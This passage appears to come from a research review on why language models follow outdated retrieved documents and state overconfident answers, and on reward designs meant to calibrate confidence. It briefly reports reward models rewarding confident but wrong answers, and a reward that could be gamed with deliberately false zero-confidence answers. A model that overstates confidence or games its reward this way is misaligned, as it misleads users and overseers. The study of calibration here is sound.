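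The researchers looked only at questions that a model answered correctly without a document, and counted how often an outdated document made it answer incorrectly. Without an instruction to trust the document, this happened for 30% of the Llama model's answers and 37% of the Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The developer's instructions can therefore cause much of the problem, but a substantial part remains without them.

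With that instruction, the rates for four open models ranged from 17% to 91%, depending on the model and subject. The models were most resistant on software and least resistant on medicine. Larger models were not consistently safer. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of questions correctly without a document, but it abandoned 74 of its 83 correct answers on medicine when given outdated documents.

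The models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they were not ignoring search results in general. They had trouble deciding when a document should override what they had learned in training. Ahmed and colleagues supplied the outdated documents themselves, so these rates do not show how often a real search would cause the error. They also tested no base models, so they could not tell whether tuning makes models more likely to follow a document.

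For 50 cases, the researchers kept the document and question the same but changed the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, so that the document was valid on one date and outdated on the other. Changing the date had only a modest effect on the models' answers. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the newer answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when that information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table.

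To check that the models were using this information, Ahmed and colleagues swapped the activations at the answering date between prompts in which the document was valid and prompts in which it was outdated. The swap strongly shifted the models' preference between the old and new answers. Swapping the activations at the document's date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect. The larger models can therefore compare dates and use the result when they have the date a fact stopped being true. A match report from March that names Varga as coach does not contain that date, because nobody knew then that he would leave in June.

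A search system can reduce the problem by ranking newer documents higher. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking method that combined relevance, date and signs that a later document had replaced an earlier one. With this method, the share of correct answers that were overturned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, provided that the dates were accurate.

Search engines often get the dates of web pages wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated January 14 but mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Websites can change a page without changing its date, and a page may display new headlines beside an old article. A club's history page could look current because its sidebar shows yesterday's match result, while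 the main text still names Varga as head coach.

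## Training and scoring changes that alter confidence

An experiment that changes only the reward gives stronger evidence about whether the reward affects confidence than a comparison between a base model and a finished assistant. If confidence changes too, the reward was part of the cause. Blending in the base model's weights and smoothing the training targets can also lower confidence, but these methods don't change the reward, so they can't test its effect.

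### Two corrections to the reward in RLHF

Leng and colleagues found that reward models give higher rewards to answers with high confidence scores, even when the answers are bad. To correct this, they devised two modifications to PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF.

PPO-M retrains the reward model. As in their test for the bias, the researchers attached high and low confidence scores to copies of the better and the worse answer in each pair. They then trained an existing reward model further, to minimise

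$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_c,\text{high}) - r(y_c,\text{low})\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(y_r,\text{low}) - r(y_r,\text{high})\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the preferred answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. This loss is small when the reward model likes high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Nobody has to check whether the answers are true, because the existing preference stands in for correctness. RLHF then proceeds as usual with the retrained reward model.

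PPO-C keeps the original reward model and adjusts its scores during training. When a prompt asks for confidence, PPO-C removes the confidence number from the answer before scoring it, so the number cannot bias the score $\hat r$. The final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

where $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores and $s$ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 3 earns 5 if the model stated full confidence and 1 if it stated none. An answer that scores 0 earns −1 with full confidence and 1 with none.

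Leng and colleagues also trained a control with the original reward model and no correction. As with PPO-M and PPO-C, a quarter of the control's single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score. The averages below, calculated from the published results, cover six tests on which the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

| Training | Llama3-8B: ECE | Llama3-8B: accuracy | Mistral-7B: ECE | Mistral-7B: accuracy |
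|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 0.43 | 51% | 0.40 | 55% |
| Plain RLHF | 0.41 | 54% | 0.40 | 56% |
| Control | 0.46 | 54% | 0.41 | 55% |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 54% | 0.33 | 56% |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 54% | 0.35 | 55% |

PPO-M differs from the control only in its reward model, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is eight or nine points lower with almost the same accuracy. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias raises stated confidence. Models trained with either correction scored close to plain RLHF on two tests of open-ended conversation and problem solving, so neither correction did much harm to general ability.

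Plain RLHF, which used no prompts that asked for confidence, left the average expected calibration error (ECE) about where it was, so the averages hardly support Leng and colleagues' conclusion that it worsens calibration. The biased reward model harmed calibration more in the control, where the training prompts asked for a confidence score that it could reward.

The corrections mostly lowered confidence in all answers, whether right or wrong. Mistral's average stated confidence, estimated as accuracy plus ECE, was between 85% and 91% on all six tests after PPO-M, compared with 92% to 100% in the control. Its accuracy after PPO-M ranged from 10% to 89%. On SciQ, a science test, PPO-M lowered the ECE to 0.01, so Mistral's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. However, the AUROC was 0.51, which means its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. PPO-M improved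 this distinction in some cases where Mistral reasoned in writing first. On school mathematics, its AUROC was 0.60 with PPO-M and 0.51 in the control.

The formulas help explain this, because neither correction rewards a model for honestly stating an intermediate confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of scoring 3 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, and the running average is still 1. Under PPO-C, the average reward is 2.6 for full confidence and only 1.96 for a confidence of 0.6. PPO-M has a similar threshold, since its reward model should favour high confidence on any kind of answer that people preferred more than half the time.

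Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C would help the fan in September, because PPO-M relies on raters' preferences and PPO-C on the reward model's scores. If the raters looked up the club in June, or the reward model's training data ends in March, "Varga" counts as a good answer and the model gets a higher reward for stating it confidently.

### Removing the penalty on hedges

A developer can also correct a reward model without retraining it. Fein and colleagues gave reward models the same answers with and without a hedge, and averaged the final layer's activations for each version. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents hedging. For any new answer with activations $\mathbf{h}$, they computed

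$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

and let the reward model calculate its score from the result. With $\alpha$ at 1, the part of the activations that lies along the hedging direction disappears. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, half of it remains.

Before the correction, most of the reward models scored plain answers above hedged ones, whether or not they ranked the question correctly. Afterwards, all five scored plain answers higher on questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they ranked wrongly. The reward models therefore contained some information about their errors, which the penalty on hedges had hidden. The correction left their average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, unchanged at 70.1%.

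Explicit labels of "low", "medium" and "high" confidence were harder to correct. Fein and colleagues built separate directions for these labels and measured how well the label a reward model preferred correlated with whether the model could pick the right answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the directions completely raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but a removal strength of $\alpha = 1.5$ reduced it to almost zero. For Skywork-Llama-8B, complete removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because it also removed useful information. A developer would have to choose the strength separately for each reward model.

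These experiments show what causes a reward model to penalise hedges. They do not show whether the correction changes a language model's confidence, because Fein and colleagues did not train one on the corrected scores. The correction also depends on the reward model's own uncertainty, so a reward model with a March cutoff would probably still score "Varga" higher without a hedge than with one.

### Paying for honest confidence

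Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, score the confidence number directly. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), asks a model for an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and pays

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the rewards are:

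| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An answer that has a chance $p$ of being right and is stated with confidence $q$ earns $p^2 - (q-p)^2$ on average. The model therefore earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating confidence $p$, which earns $p^2$.

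The correctness term keeps a model from scoring best by giving deliberately false answers with zero confidence. Under the squared penalty alone, such an answer would receive no penalty, while an answer with a calibrated confidence of 70% would receive an average penalty of 0.21. Log loss could not replace the squared penalty because its penalties are too large. An answer with a calibrated confidence of 50% would then score an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, which is worse than the deliberately false answer's score of zero.

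Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. A second copy received only the correctness reward. They then gave both copies six tests that neither had trained on.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: ECE | Other tests: AUROC |
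|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The figures for the correctness reward are consistent with a model that states about 100% confidence every time. RLCR improved the ranking as well as the average, unlike PPO-M on Mistral's direct answers. RLCR's error on unfamiliar tests was still 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

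The only other difference between the two copies was that RLCR told the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty. To separate the effect of this instruction from that of the reward, Damani and colleagues added the instruction to the correctness-only copy, which lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of RLCR raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

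A second experiment, on mathematics, had a similar result. With RLCR, ECE was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects. With the correctness reward alone, it was 0.26 on mathematics and 0.49 on other subjects. A short stage of supervised training before RLCR reduced ECE further but lowered accuracy on the other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

These comparisons show that the choice of reward can cause or prevent overconfidence, but they use an answer key rather than human preferences. The key also sets the date for which the model's stated confidence is honest, as the date of rating does with human raters. If the key listed coaches' names from June, RLCR would teach the model to keep stating for years the 95% confidence that was right in June.

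### Matching words to the model's own doubt

An assistant may also be uncertain without expressing it. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to state confidence that matches how often they give the same answer when asked repeatedly. If a model names Varga as a club's coach in six of ten attempts, it should state about 60% confidence in that answer, whether or not Varga is the current coach.

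Their method, RLMF, works in several steps. The model writes several answers to a question and attaches a confidence number to each sentence. The trainer compares each number with the consistency of that claim across samples, and counts the share of sentences where the two are close. The model also predicts this share. The trainer then turns the error in the prediction into a score:

$$Z = 1 - (\text{predicted share} - \text{actual share})^2$$

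If three of four sentences match, $Z$ is 0.96 when the model predicted 95% and 0.75 when it predicted 25%. For answers whose stated confidence matches consistency better than average, training multiplies by $1 + Z$ the part of their advantage over the other samples that comes from this match. The model therefore learns most from answers whose stated confidence matched its consistency and for which it accurately predicted how well they would match. Smaller parts of the reward cover correctness, ordinary calibration and format.

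Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten data sets. In the table, "match" is a score from 0 to 1 for how well stated confidence fits consistency. The Brier score measures how far consistency is from the truth, so lower is better. "Ordinary RL" uses the same rewards without the multiplier.

| | Match | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
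| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary RL | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary RL | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

After RLMF, both models had a closer match than GPT-5 (0.61) or Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), even though those two were given a prompt designed to improve it. A separate language model then replaced the confidence numbers with hedges in ordinary language, and the match stayed at 0.82 and 0.83. This step matters because users rarely see confidence numbers.

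A model's stated confidence can match its own doubt more closely and still be less accurate. For Llama, ordinary RL matched the model's doubt less closely but had the lower (better) Brier score. If a model gives the outdated answer "Varga" in all ten attempts, "I'm certain it's Varga" perfectly matches its consistency and would earn a high score for faithfulness.

RLMF could still help if the model is uncertain between Varga and his predecessors but tuning has trained it not to express that uncertainty. After RLMF, the fan would read "probably Varga". It is doubtful that such cases are common, because Pletenev and colleagues found only weak links between tuned models' uncertainty and whether a fact changes over time.

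### Tuning towards a particular year

Some outdated answers were already out of date at the training cutoff, and tuning can help with those. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) collected 20,148 questions that each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. GPT-4 wrote the questions from dated Wikipedia tables, and a manual check found 185 of 200 examples correct. The questions contained no date. The researchers scored each model's answers by word overlap, from 0 to 100, against the correct answers for every year.

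Llama-2's cutoff is September 2022, but its 70-billion-parameter version gave answers that best matched the facts as of 2019. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because the training data contains less text about the most recent years. A model may therefore name the previous coach even if its training text includes Varga's appointment.

| Version of Llama-2 70B | Score on 2021 answers | Score on 2022 answers | Best score for any year |
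|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Tülu 2 (ordinary instruction tuning) | 19.1 | 16.2 | 50.1 |
| Base model, prompted for 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Tuned to 2022 | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Tuned to the latest year known for each question | 23.5 | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Ordinary instruction tuning did not make the answers more recent. Tuning the model to give 2022 answers raised its score for that year by 62%, even though neither the training nor the test questions mentioned a year. Zhao and colleagues wanted to bring out recent knowledge rather than add new facts, so they chose 5,000 training questions for which the base model could already produce the 2022 answer at least some of the time. The gains were no larger on test questions that resembled the training questions. A prompt with the words "as of year 2022" and five examples worked almost as well as tuning to 2022.

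Tuning a model on old questions and answers could also make its answers more outdated than its training text alone would. When the researchers tuned Llama-2 on Natural Questions, its answers shifted towards those that were correct in 2017, perhaps because much of that data set reflects the facts of that time.

The version in the last row of the table learned to begin its answers by stating the year its knowledge came from. A similar caveat would help the fan by showing that the name "Varga" comes from March's information. Zhao and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers but not the models' confidence in them, so it is unclear whether tuning a model to a recent year also makes it more confident in the name it gives. None of these versions can name Lindqvist, who was appointed after the cutoff.

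### Confidence that falls with time

To handle such a change, a model would have to lower its confidence as its knowledge ages, and do so faster for coaches than for capitals. A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no method that trains a model to do this. The nearest was *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), on training models to abstain on time-sensitive questions. In its task, the model receives a question with a passage, or with facts taken from one, and must either answer or reply "No Answer" rather than give a probability that declines over the years.

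RLCR's reward could in principle teach the decline, if training scored the same answer at several dates. Suppose again that a coach named in March has a 95% chance of still being in the job in June, and that 20% of clubs change coach each year. The average rewards would be:

| Date of the question | Chance that the name is right | Always states 95% | Always states 77% | States the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
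| June | 95% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| One year later | 76% | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Two years later | 61% | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Average | 77% | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

A model that cannot tell the date does best by always stating 77%, which is too low in June and too high two years later. Only a model that knows the date can earn the rewards in the last column. For capital cities, the best confidence to state would stay near 95%, so training with the same reward would teach the model to treat the two kinds of fact differently. Zhang and Choi's discount for age uses a separate predictor to make a similar adjustment after the model has answered.

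Developers could get the data without waiting years by using a model whose training text ends in 2023. They could ask it questions dated from 2023 to 2026 about who holds a post at a club, and score each answer by who held the post on that date. The training would also reward newer names whenever the model happened to produce them, so a fair test would need different clubs and, ideally, a later period.

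A model told the current date may still write as if it were a different year. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small OLMo 2 model with the current year in its system prompt and then changed that year. The model stated the new year correctly in 94.6% of 351 cases, but its verb tenses implied that year in only 1.7%. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, stated the new year every time and shifted its tenses in 53% of cases.

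A model would also need an accurate estimate of how old its knowledge is. In *LLMLagBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its cutoff as September 2022, but its developer gives April 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024 instead of January 2025. If these models relied on the dates they gave, they would overestimate the age of their knowledge by 19 months and nine months respectively, and be too cautious about facts that may have changed. Supplying the developer's date would reduce this error. But Llama-3.3-70B's measured knowledge ended more than two years before its stated cutoff, so the official date would lead that model to underestimate the age of its knowledge.
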